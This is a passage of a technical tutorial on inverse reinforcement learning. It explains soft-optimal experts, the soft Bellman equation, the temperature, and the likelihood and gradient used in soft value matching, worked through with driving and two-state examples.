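# Soft-optimal experts and soft value matching in reward learning

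## The problem of learning a reward from an expert's choices

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what someone is pursuing from a record of what they do. That someone is called the expert, and may be a taxi driver, a physician or another computer program. What the expert pursues is represented as a reward, which is a number for each thing the expert might do in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the reward, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Chess suits that approach, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Hardly anyone could assign a comparable number to a lane change on a wet motorway.

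Many current methods assume that the expert is soft-optimal, which roughly means that the expert takes better actions more often than worse ones but doesn't always take the best. A reward fits the expert's recorded choices if it implies similar choice probabilities, and fitting a reward this way is sometimes called soft value matching. The main reason to assume soft-optimality is that the simpler assumption, that the expert makes no mistakes, causes problems.

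### A driver on a two-lane road

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) sets out the terms used here. Suppose a driver on a road with a slow lane and a fast lane makes one decision a minute. The *state*, s, is everything about the situation that matters to the next decision, which here is just the lane. The *action*, a, is to stay or to change lanes. The *transition probabilities*, p(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. On an open road, a driver who tries to move from the slow lane to the fast lane succeeds with probability 1, while in traffic the probability might be 0.7. The *reward*, r(s, a), is what the driver gains in one step. In this example, a minute in the fast lane is worth 1 and a minute in the slow lane 0, and each attempt to change lanes subtracts 0.5 for the effort. A process like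 this, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, is a *Markov decision process*.

Later rewards usually count for less. The *discount*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay, and the *return* is the discounted total:

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a driver who starts in the slow lane, changes lanes immediately and then stays there has a return of −0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 8.5. A driver who never leaves the slow lane has a return of 0. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. Here that means changing lanes immediately. A *demonstration* is a record of the expert's states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on.

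The analyst has a log of states, actions and next states, but no rewards. The analyst usually treats the discount as known and has to find rewards r(s, a) that would account for the log. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, says the missing rewards are what make the problem "inverse".

### Copying the driver, or recovering the reward

*Behavioural cloning* is an easier way to use the same log. It fits a policy to the recorded state-action pairs by supervised learning. If the driver changed lanes on nine occasions out of ten, the cloned policy changes lanes with probability 0.9. The method doesn't require a discount factor, transition probabilities or the assumption that the driver had a goal.

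One reason to want more than a clone is that we may want to know the reward itself. Kang's examples include a health economist who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit when they choose treatments. A clone of the physicians would reproduce their choices without showing how they make that trade-off. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also mention preference elicitation, where knowing the rewards is a goal in itself.

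The other reason is that surroundings change. Suppose the traffic thickens until only one attempted lane change in twenty succeeds. Being in the fast lane is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so an attempt now brings 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45 on average. That is less than the 0.5 penalty for trying, so the driver should stay in the current lane. Anyone who knows the reward can redo this calculation, while a clone trained on the open road keeps trying to change lanes nine times in ten. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Stuart Russell with the general point that a reward transfers better than a policy, because even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make the policy unsuitable.

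Rawat and Rust give a more consequential example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate has varied so little that past behaviour alone is almost no guide to what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues recovered car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. In a smaller test that Rawat and Rust also recount, Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". A controller that had learned to imitate the expert then failed completely, whereas an agent using the recovered reward developed a new crawling gait.

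Some people who have a log of expert behaviour may not need the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their learner performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is probably enough for someone who wants the same task done in the same place. The Danish forecast does need the reward, and its accuracy depends on which reward it uses, because two rewards that explain the old behaviour equally well can imply different behaviour under new conditions.

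### The trouble with a perfect expert

The natural first assumption is that the expert always takes the best action. In a Markov decision process, this means the expert takes one particular action in each state with probability 1, unless several actions tie for best.

That causes trouble because of how likelihood works. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the recorded data would have if the hypothesis were true. If a coin lands heads, heads, tails, and p is its chance of landing heads, the likelihood of p is p × p × (1 − p). That is 0.125 for a fair coin, 0.148 for p = 2/3 (the value with the highest likelihood) and 0 for a coin with two heads. The single tail rules out the two-headed coin, however many heads come before or after it.

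When one action is best, a perfectly optimal driver takes it every time. Suppose a real driver joins the road in the slow lane on ten mornings, changes lanes immediately on nine of them, and stays in the slow lane on the tenth, perhaps distracted by the radio.

| Probability of changing lanes | Likelihood of nine changes and one stay, in the recorded order |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0091 |
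| 0.9 | 0.0387 |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 |

Every reward that makes changing lanes strictly better has likelihood zero because the driver stayed on the tenth morning, and every reward that makes staying strictly better has likelihood zero because the driver changed on the other nine. The only rewards left are those under which the driver has no preference between the lanes. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because every policy has a return of 0. One slip in ten is therefore enough to push the analyst towards a reward that doesn't favor any choice over another.

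The zero reward is a problem even when the expert's recorded choices contain no mistakes, because every behaviour is optimal under it. Ng and Russell (2000) ran into this difficulty immediately when they posed the problem of learning a reward for machine learning in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. According to the abstract, they addressed it by preferring the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected to a later method of the same family. They argued that it suffers when no single reward makes the recorded behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This happens often, because the expert is imperfect or the analyst's description of the states omits something the expert cared about.

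In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to replace each bus's engine. If mileage is all that matters, the optimal policy is never to replace an engine below some threshold mileage and always to replace it above. Zurcher replaced engines at mileages from 82,400 to 387,300, which no single threshold can produce. Rust also didn't think it honest to work out the optimal rule and then add a random error to make it fit, because this would treat Zurcher as optimising in the theory but as randomly failing to optimise in the statistics.

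A graded model of choice makes the probability of an action rise with the action's value (exponentially, in the usual version) but never reach 0 or 1, so the tenth morning is improbable rather than impossible. The data can also count against the zero reward, because the model predicts that a driver with nothing at stake will pick each action half the time. In the table, the data are about forty times less probable under that reward than under one that makes the driver change lanes with probability 0.9.

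This only partly fixes the second fault, because infinitely many rewards still imply exactly the same choice probabilities, and no amount of data from a single environment can distinguish them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch characterise the full set of such rewards in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

Graded models usually also include *entropy*, which measures how undecided a choice is. It is the average of −log(probability) over the possible outcomes. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has entropy 0.69, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33, and a two-headed coin has 0. In the version that Gleave and Toyer present, the expert maximises return plus an entropy bonus, so it gains a little by spreading its choices over several actions. The bonus lets the analyst treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so any set of recorded demonstrations has some probability.

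Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, compared the two assumptions on a simulated helicopter. They produced five flawed recordings of a hover, each 100 steps long, by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller. A method that looks for a cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) under which the recording is optimal did badly, because no such function exists for these recordings. A controller built on the cost from their graded model did at least as well as the recordings when measured by the original cost, and often better. The test favored the graded model, since random noise around an optimal controller is close to what such a model assumes. A human pilot with a persistent bad habit would be a harder test.

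### From bus engines to taxi routes

Economists studied the problem first. Rust used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses to infer costs from Zurcher's replacement decisions. In a footnote, Rust called this the "inverse" of the usual question in operations research, which is to derive the best replacement rule from known costs. To allow for variation in the choices, Rust assumed that Zurcher knew things about each bus that the odometer did not show. Machine learning researchers came to the problem separately, starting with Ng and Russell in 2000, who wanted to model how people and animals learn and to build artificial agents that behave well in a particular domain. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir were the first in machine learning to use a graded likelihood, in 2007.

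Ziebart and colleagues published the entropy version a year later, using data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers who covered more than 100,000 miles. On trips held back from training, the routes their model rated most likely shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 75.3% for the margin method they had criticised and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. A cruder graded model reached 77.3%, so more than half of the gain over the margin method was available without the entropy method. The 2010 paper then extended the approach to environments where chance affects what happens next. Gleave and Toyer explain that the original version is flawed in these environments because it counts the randomness of the environment as well as that of the expert, and so favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

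Economists and computer scientists long developed their methods separately. Kang proves that Rust's kind of model and the entropy-based kind give the same choice probabilities for the same reward, once their randomness is on the same scale. We therefore can't tell from any log of states and actions which account of the expert is true.

The graded model is still a sketch. It needs a precise definition of a soft-optimal policy, given that each choice depends on the value of later choices that are themselves graded. It also needs a way to compute the likelihood of a particular setting of the reward's parameters from a log that contains actions but no rewards, and conditions under which a search for the best setting converges.

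## What it means for an expert to be soft-optimal

We can define soft-optimality in two steps. The first is a rule for choosing an action in a single state, given the value of each action. The second requires that we calculate those values assuming the expert will keep choosing by the same rule.

### A single choice

Suppose the expert has a few actions available and that action a is worth Q(a), counting its immediate reward and everything that follows. Instead of picking one action outright, the expert picks a probability q(a) for each and makes the following score as large as possible:

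Σ q(a) Q(a) + λ H(q)

The first term is the average value of the action taken. H(q) = −Σ q(a) log q(a) is the entropy, and the *temperature*, λ > 0, sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. Without the entropy term, the expert would put all the probability on the best action. With it, every action gets some probability. The slope of −q log q grows without bound as q approaches 0, so moving a small enough amount of probability onto an action that had none always increases the total.

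At the maximum, the expert can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another, so a little extra probability must add the same amount to the score whichever action gets it. That amount is Q(a) − λ log q(a) − λ. It follows that Q(a) − λ log q(a) is the same number for every action. Call this number V. Rearranging gives the probabilities:

q(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/λ)

Since these have to add up to 1,

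V = λ log Σ exp(Q(a)/λ)

The rule for the probabilities is a *softmax*, and the formula for V is a *log-sum-exp*. V is also the expert's score, because the score is the average of Q(a) − λ log q(a), which equals V for every action. The score has only one maximum because it is strictly concave in the probabilities.

The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. It is at least the largest Q(a) and exceeds it by at most λ log |A|, where |A| is the number of actions. With λ = 1, two actions worth 6.24 each give V = 6.93, which is log 2 = 0.69 above the maximum, the largest gap possible with two actions. Actions worth 7.63 and 6.24 give V = 7.85, and the expert takes the better one four times in five.

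### A chain of choices

In a Markov decision process, the worth of an action is its reward plus the discounted worth of the state it leads to:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

Here E averages over the next state s′, using the transition probabilities. The first line is the *soft Bellman equation*, and the Q and V that satisfy both lines are the *soft Q-values* and *soft values*. As Gleave and Toyer point out, the ordinary version has the same structure with a hard maximum in place of the log-sum-exp. The *soft-optimal policy* applies the single-state rule everywhere:

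π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

This policy has the highest expected discounted total of reward plus λ times entropy among all policies. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) base a learning algorithm on this result in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*. The name "soft-optimal" appears in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

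The definition is circular, since V depends on Q and Q depends on V, so we need to know that it has a solution and that there is only one. Start with any guess for the soft values, substitute it into the right-hand side and read off a new guess. Now do the same with another guess that differs from the original by at most d in every state:

- The two sets of Q-values differ by at most γd, because the rewards are the same, averaging over next states can't enlarge a difference, and the discount shrinks it.
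- The log-sum-exp can't enlarge the difference either. Adding c to every Q-value multiplies every exponential by exp(c/λ), which adds exactly c to V, and raising a Q-value never lowers V.
- The new guesses therefore differ by at most γd.

A rule that shrinks every difference by a fixed factor like this is a *contraction*. There is only one solution, because the rule would have to leave two distinct solutions unchanged and also bring them closer together, which is impossible. Repeated substitution converges on that solution from any starting point. With γ = 0.9, two guesses that start 10 apart are less than 0.01 apart after 66 rounds. Kang gives the full proof, which takes hardly more work than the one for the ordinary Bellman equation.

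Once the discount, temperature and transition probabilities are fixed, each reward has exactly one soft-optimal policy. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that this is also true when states and actions are continuous. An analyst needs this uniqueness to predict from a reward how often the expert takes each action. But soft-optimality alone doesn't restrict behaviour much, since any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is soft-optimal for some reward.

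### An expert with two states

In this example, an expert has states 1 and 2, a discount of 0.9 and a temperature of 1. In either state, action a leads to state 1 and action b leads to state 2. Action b always has a reward of 0. Action a has a reward of 0.562 in state 1 and −0.825 in state 2, so the expert is rewarded for staying in state 1 and penalized for returning to it from state 2.

| State | Action | Reward | Soft Q-value | Probability |
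| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a | 0.562 | 7.63 | 0.8 |
| 1 | b | 0 | 6.24 | 0.2 |
| 2 | a | −0.825 | 6.24 | 0.5 |
| 2 | b | 0 | 6.24 | 0.5 |

The soft values are about 7.85 in state 1 and 6.93 in state 2. As a check on the first row, taking a in state 1 earns 0.562 now and leads back to state 1, which is worth 0.9 × 7.85 = 7.07 after discounting, for a total of 7.63. In state 2, the negative reward for action a exactly cancels the advantage of being in state 1 afterwards, so the expert chooses each action with probability 1/2.

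An expert that started in state 1 and always chose a would have a return of 0.562 + 0.9 × 0.562 + … = 5.62. Its policy has no entropy, so its score is also 5.62. The soft-optimal expert's expected return from state 1 is only 2.37, but its discounted entropy adds 5.48, which brings its score to 7.85, the soft value of state 1.

A soft-optimal expert therefore does not maximise return. Here it earns less than half of the available return, because choosing evenly between two actions adds an entropy bonus of 0.69 at this temperature, which is more than the largest available reward. Whether a soft-optimal expert is nearly optimal depends on how large the rewards are relative to λ.

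### An expert with private reasons

Rawat and Rust raise the objection, on behalf of economists, that it isn't obvious why anyone would want to be unpredictable, since economists usually suppose that people care about a policy only for the rewards it brings. The economists' derivation gives the same probabilities without assuming that people value entropy.

Suppose the expert always takes the best action, but knows something the analyst doesn't. Before each choice it sees a private *shock* ε(a) for every action, such as a driver's sudden need to reach the next exit, and takes the action with the largest Q(a) + ε(a). The shocks are independent across actions and over time, and they follow a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. With scale λ and a mean of zero, the probability that a shock is at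 most x is

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/λ − 0.577))

where 0.577 is Euler's constant. To find the distribution of the best total, multiply together the probabilities that each Q(a) + ε(a) is at most x. The exponents add up, and the result is

exp(−exp(−(x − V)/λ − 0.577)), with V = λ log Σ exp(Q(a)/λ)

This is the original Gumbel distribution moved up by V, so the best total averages V, the same log-sum-exp as before. We get the choice probabilities by multiplying the probability density of action a's total at x by the probability that every other total is lower. The product is exp((Q(a) − V)/λ) times the density of the best total at x. Integrating over x leaves exp((Q(a) − V)/λ), which is the softmax. Since the average value of a future state is again V, the same soft Bellman equation links the states.

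The entropy term also has a counterpart in this account, which is the average shock of the action the expert chooses. When the expert takes action a, its shock averages −λ log π(a | s), so less likely choices have stronger private reasons behind them on average. In state 1 of the example, the expert takes b one time in five, and b's shock then averages 1.61. When the expert takes a instead, a's shock averages 0.22. The overall average is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50, which is the entropy of an 80–20 choice. The entropy account treats this quantity as a bonus for being unpredictable, while Rawat and Rust treat it as the average of the rewards that the expert sees and the analyst doesn't.

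The match extends to the estimation methods built on the two accounts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) proves that Rust's method for bus engines and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. We can't tell from a log of states and actions which explanation is true, but it still matters. A machine that maximises return under the rewards recovered in the example will always choose a. This improves on the expert if the b choices were slips, but if the expert had good private reasons for them, the machine loses whatever value those reasons carried. Harold Zurcher, for example, may well have known which engines were about to fail, and a replacement rule based on mileage alone would not use that knowledge.

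The economists' account also helps show what the model leaves out. A driver who is late for work has a private reason that lasts the whole trip, but the derivation assumes new, independent shocks at every step. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that this assumption and the Gumbel distribution are restrictive, and that economists adopted them largely because they keep the computation manageable. Normally distributed shocks, for example, would not give a simple formula for the probabilities.

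### Why this formula and not another

Many rules other than the softmax also give better actions higher probabilities. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, looks for conditions that single out the softmax when there are at least three actions. One is that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values, whatever other actions are available. Let ψ(d) be the odds when the difference is d, and let d₁ be the difference between a and b and d₂ the difference between b and c. The odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂). If better actions must also be more likely, only an exponential function satisfies this equation, and the softmax follows. The argument goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959.

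This fixes the probabilities but not the value of having the choice. To get the log-sum-exp, Pitis adds the condition that an action's probability depends only on how much value the expert would lose if that action disappeared. Pitis calls this a strong assumption and says the derivation relies heavily on it. This condition is harder to motivate than the one on odds, so I put more weight on the derivation of the softmax than on that of the entropy bonus.

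Even the condition on odds fails when some actions are near-copies of each other. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax gives the ten paraphrases together about 91% of the probability and the one distinct reply about 9%. An expert who sees only two distinct ideas would presumably give each half the probability. The analyst's list of actions is therefore a modelling assumption, because splitting one action into several changes the predicted behaviour.

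### Policies that are easy to confuse

Papers in this field use similar names for different policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the three common ones together:

- A *return-optimal* policy is optimal in the ordinary sense.
- A *Boltzmann-rational* policy applies a softmax to the ordinary Q-values, which assume that the expert will behave return-optimally after the current action. Skalse and Abate give Ramachandran and Amir's method as an example.
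- A soft-optimal policy applies a softmax to the soft Q-values, which assume that the expert will go on making graded choices and count the entropy of those choices.

All three policies behave differently in the two-state example.

| Policy | Probability of a in state 1 | Probability of a in state 2 | Return from state 1 | Return plus entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return-optimal | 1 | 1 | 5.62 | 5.62 |
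| Boltzmann-rational | 0.86 | 0.60 | 3.22 | 7.71 |
| Soft-optimal | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.37 | 7.85 |

The last two rows differ because the advantage of being in state 1 rather than state 2 depends on how the expert will act afterwards. For an expert that will act return-optimally from then on, the advantage is 1.39, or 1.25 after discounting, so giving up 0.825 to return to state 1 is clearly worthwhile. The soft-optimal expert will sometimes leave state 1 again, and it gets more entropy in state 2, where it chooses each action with equal probability. Its advantage is therefore only 0.92, or 0.825 after discounting, which equals what it gives up to return.

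A Boltzmann-rational expert thus plans as if its current choice were random but its later ones were not. Haarnoja and colleagues draw a similar contrast with methods that raise entropy at the current step without directing the agent toward states where entropy will be high later. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with several connections that is slightly faster if nothing goes wrong. A perfect planner takes the connections, but someone who expects to make mistakes may prefer the direct train, and the soft-optimal model captures some of this caution.

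Papers use the names of these policies inconsistently. Pitis, for example, uses "Boltzmann rationality" for the policy called soft-optimal here. The Bellman equation is a safer way to identify the policy, since it has a log-sum-exp for soft-optimal policies and a maximum for Boltzmann-rational ones.

Some papers use a softmax-weighted average instead. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018), a method for inferring what an agent thinks from how it forages, applies a softmax to the ordinary Q-values of the softmax policy. The agent expects its later choices to be random but gets no reward for their entropy. In the two-state example, this gives probabilities of 0.84 and 0.57 for a, between those of the other two softmax policies. The contraction argument no longer works with this average, because raising one Q-value can lower it.

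Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a process with two states, two actions and a discount of 0.98 in which this rule has two distinct solutions over a range of temperatures. At a temperature of about 0.06, a standard learning algorithm moved back and forth between them without converging. Asadi and Littman proposed a replacement that averages the exponentials before taking the logarithm. It restores the single solution, and it differs from the log-sum-exp only by a constant when every state has the same number of actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, two solutions would mean that one reward predicts two different sets of choice probabilities, which would make its likelihood ambiguous.

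### What the temperature does

As λ approaches 0, the log-sum-exp approaches the ordinary maximum and the soft-optimal policy approaches a return-optimal one. As λ grows, the rewards matter less and the choices approach uniform. With the rewards in the two-state example fixed, the policy changes with λ as follows.

| Temperature | Probability of a in state 1 | Probability of a in state 2 | Return from state 1 |
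| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | above 0.9999 | 0.99 | 5.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 4.87 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.37 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.50 | −0.11 |

Return can never rise with temperature, and Pitis includes a short proof. Let policy 1 be soft-optimal at a low temperature λ₁ and policy 2 at a higher temperature λ₂. Write J for each policy's return and H for its discounted total of entropy. Each policy is the best at its own temperature, so

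J₁ + λ₁H₁ ≥ J₂ + λ₁H₂

J₂ + λ₂H₂ ≥ J₁ + λ₂H₁

Adding these shows that H₂ is at least as large as H₁. By the first line, J₁ − J₂ is then at least λ₁(H₂ − H₁), which can't be negative.

The return lost to entropy is at most λ log |A|/(1 − γ), because a policy's entropy can't exceed log |A| at any step. This bound is very loose at small temperatures. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the loss shrinks exponentially in 1/λ, at a rate that depends on the problem. At λ = 0.1 in the example, the bound is 0.69, while the actual loss from state 1 is less than one millionth. An expert with a low temperature is therefore close to return-optimal, but it stops being so rather abruptly as the temperature rises.

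If several actions tie for the highest return, the limit as λ approaches 0 isn't necessarily an even split between them. Jhaveri and colleagues show that in finite problems the limit is the return-optimal policy closest to a reference policy, which here means the one with the most total entropy. Suppose two actions bring the same return, but one leads to a final choice between two equally good options and the other to a single option. The final choice is worth an extra λ log 2, so with γ = 0.9 the odds in favour of the action that leads to it are exp(0.9 log 2) = 1.87 to 1, and the expert takes that action 65% of the time. The temperature λ cancels out, so the preference remains however small λ becomes.

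The temperature and the size of the rewards can't be learned separately. If we multiply every reward and λ by ten, every soft Q-value also goes up tenfold, so Q/λ and the policy stay the same. An expert with rewards of 5.62 and −8.25 at a temperature of 10 is therefore indistinguishable from the one in the example. A careless expert with a lot at stake can leave the same records as a careful expert with little at stake. Pitis concludes that claims about the right temperature are meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the reward. The usual practice is to set λ = 1 and fit the rewards on that scale, so a reward of 0.562 measures how strongly the expert favours an action relative to its own noise.

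## How soft values turn reward parameters into a likelihood

To work back from recorded choices to a reward, the analyst usually writes the reward as a formula with adjustable numbers, its *parameters* θ, and adjusts them until the soft-optimal policy resembles the expert's. *Soft value matching* means choosing θ so that the soft values it implies give the expert's actions their observed probabilities. If π_E is the expert's policy, this requires

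λ log π_E(a | s) = Q_θ(s, a) − V_θ(s)

for every state and action. In the two-state example, the expert takes a in state 1 with probability 0.8, and log 0.8 = −0.22 does equal 7.63 − 7.85. The phrase comes from Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, where the abstract uses it without a definition, and this is the most natural reading of it.

An exact match is rarely possible because observed frequencies are noisy and the reward formula may be too simple to reproduce the expert's behaviour. The analyst therefore uses the likelihood to measure how close a given θ comes.

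### From parameters to a likelihood

Getting from θ to a likelihood takes four steps:

1. The parameters fix a reward r_θ(s, a) for every state and action.
2. Repeated substitution in the soft Bellman equation gives the soft values V_θ(s) and soft Q-values Q_θ(s, a).
3. These give the soft-optimal policy, π_θ(a | s).
4. The log-likelihood is the sum of log π_θ(a | s) over the recorded choices.

The probability of a whole record also includes the transition probabilities, but these don't depend on θ, so they drop out when we compare one θ with another. They still matter in the second step, solving for the soft values, which takes the most computation. As Sanghvi and colleagues point out, both Rust's method and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning have to repeat this step each time θ changes.

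Suppose the analyst of the two-state example knows everything except the reward for action a in state 1, and calls it θ. The true value is 0.562. A first guess of θ = 0 gives soft values of 5.28 and 4.88. The model's probability of taking a is then 0.59 in state 1 and 0.39 in state 2, both lower than the expert's 0.8 and 0.5. The guess affects state 2 as well because action a there leads to state 1, and a low θ makes state 1 less worth reaching.

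A short record can easily favour the wrong θ. If the expert takes a in state 1, then b in state 1, then a in state 2, the likelihood is 0.59 × 0.41 × 0.39 = 0.093 under θ = 0 and 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.080 under the true value, because the expert happened to make an unlikely choice early on, taking b in state 1. The true value gives the higher likelihood only on average, over many choices.

Behavioural cloning can maximise the same sum of log-probabilities, but it searches over policies directly. In the example, a clone has two free numbers, one probability for each state. A search over θ has only one, so the two probabilities must rise and fall together, and choices in state 2 help determine a reward in state 1. If the class of rewards were rich enough to produce any policy, maximising the likelihood would reproduce the observed frequencies, and the fitted policy would match the clone's.

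### The expert's reward minus a soft value

When the expert discounts future rewards, it is convenient to discount the log-likelihood too, by multiplying the action's log-probability at step t by γᵗ. Gleave and Toyer call the result a *discounted likelihood*. They note that it isn't a proper probability distribution, since it raises each action's probability to the power γᵗ, which pushes later actions' probabilities towards 1.

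It is more natural to treat the discount as the chance that an episode continues after each step, as *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) does. The expected discounted log-likelihood is then the expected ordinary log-likelihood of an episode of random length, which averages ten steps when γ = 0.9. If some θ reproduces the expert's probabilities exactly, discounting does not change the best fit, because that θ is best at every step. Otherwise, discounting gives more weight to fitting the early choices.

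The discounted version simplifies a great deal. With λ = 1, each log-probability is a soft Q-value minus a soft value, and the soft Bellman equation splits the soft Q-value into a reward and what follows:

log π_θ(a_t | s_t) = r_θ(s_t, a_t) + γ E[V_θ(s′)] − V_θ(s_t)

Now average over everything the expert might do. The soft value of the state that the expert actually reaches, V_θ(s_{t+1}), has the same average as the expected value in the formula, so we can substitute one for the other. Multiplying by γᵗ and adding up the steps gives the discounted rewards plus a series of soft values:

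γV(s₁) − V(s₀) + γ²V(s₂) − γV(s₁) + γ³V(s₃) − γ²V(s₂) + …

Each term cancels against a later one, except −V(s₀). A record that stops after T steps also leaves γᵀV(s_T), but in the example this is only about 0.0002 after 100 steps. The expected discounted log-likelihood is therefore

L(θ) = E_expert[Σ γᵗ r_θ(s_t, a_t)] − V_θ(s₀)

or, in words, the expert's expected return under θ minus the soft value of the starting state. At other temperatures the right-hand side equals λL(θ).

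Suppose the two-state expert starts in state 1. Under θ = 0, its expected return is −1.02 and the soft value is 5.28, so L = −6.30. Under θ = 0.562, its expected return is 2.37 and the soft value is 7.85, so L = −5.48.

Without the soft value, the best fit would be the θ that gives the expert the highest return, and nothing would limit the size of θ. Raising the rewards also raises the soft value, which measures what the best policy could obtain under the same reward. For example, adding 1 to every reward raises both the expert's return and the soft value by 10 and leaves L unchanged. A change in θ improves the fit only if it raises the expert's return more than the soft-optimal policy's.

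The maximum of −5.48 is minus the expert's discounted entropy. No model can do better on average, since the best prediction of a random choice is its true probabilities. This maximum exceeds the value at θ = 0 by 0.82, which is a discounted *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Under θ = 0, the expert's return plus entropy is −1.02 + 5.48 = 4.46, while the best possible score is 5.28, so the expert also falls short by 0.82. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, in general, the expert's shortfall under a reward equals λ times the divergence between the expert and that reward's soft-optimal policy.

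### The gradient

To improve θ, the analyst needs the slope of L. The expert's return is easy to differentiate, because the expert's recorded behaviour doesn't depend on θ. The soft value takes a little more work. When one soft Q-value rises slightly, the log-sum-exp rises by that amount times the probability of the action, so

∇V_θ(s) = Σ π_θ(a | s) ∇Q_θ(s, a)

∇Q_θ(s, a) = ∇r_θ(s, a) + γ E[∇V_θ(s′)]

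where ∇ is the slope with respect to θ. These are the equations for the ordinary expected return of the policy π_θ, with ∇r_θ in place of the reward. Substituting each into the other repeatedly gives

∇V_θ(s₀) = E_model[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(s_t, a_t)]

The policy also changes with θ, but this has no first-order effect, because the policy is already the best one for the current reward. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

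∇L(θ) = E_expert[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(s_t, a_t)] − E_model[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(s_t, a_t)]

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) derives this formula for tasks that continue indefinitely. It raises the reward for whatever the expert does more often than the model and lowers it for whatever the expert does less often.

In the example, ∇r_θ is 1 when the expert takes a in state 1 and 0 otherwise, so each total is a discounted count of that one event. Let n be the expert's discounted number of visits to state 1. The total over both states is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so there are 10 − n visits to state 2. The expert starts in state 1 and returns there whenever it takes a, which gives

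n = 1 + 0.9 × (0.8n + 0.5(10 − n))

The solution is n = 7.53, and the expert takes action a on 80% of these visits, for a count of 6.03. The same calculation with the model's probabilities gives the third column below.

| θ | Model's probability of a in state 1 | Model's count | Gradient | L(θ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.59 | 3.23 | +2.80 | −6.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 4.63 | +1.40 | −5.66 |
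| 0.562 | 0.80 | 6.03 | 0 | −5.48 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 8.06 | −2.03 | −5.95 |

Sanghvi and colleagues also write the gradient as a sum over individual choices. At λ = 1, the gradient of log π_θ(a | s) is ∇Q_θ(s, a) minus the average of ∇Q_θ(s, a′) over the model's own choices a′. At θ = 0, a small increase in θ raises the advantage of a over b by 1.65 times that increase in state 1 and 0.65 times in state 2. The expert chooses a more often than the model does in both states. Multiplying each excess by the number of visits and by the effect of θ gives 2.62 from state 1 and 0.18 from state 2, for the same total of 2.80. The two forms can give different results when the data are finite and the transitions are random.

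### Matching feature totals

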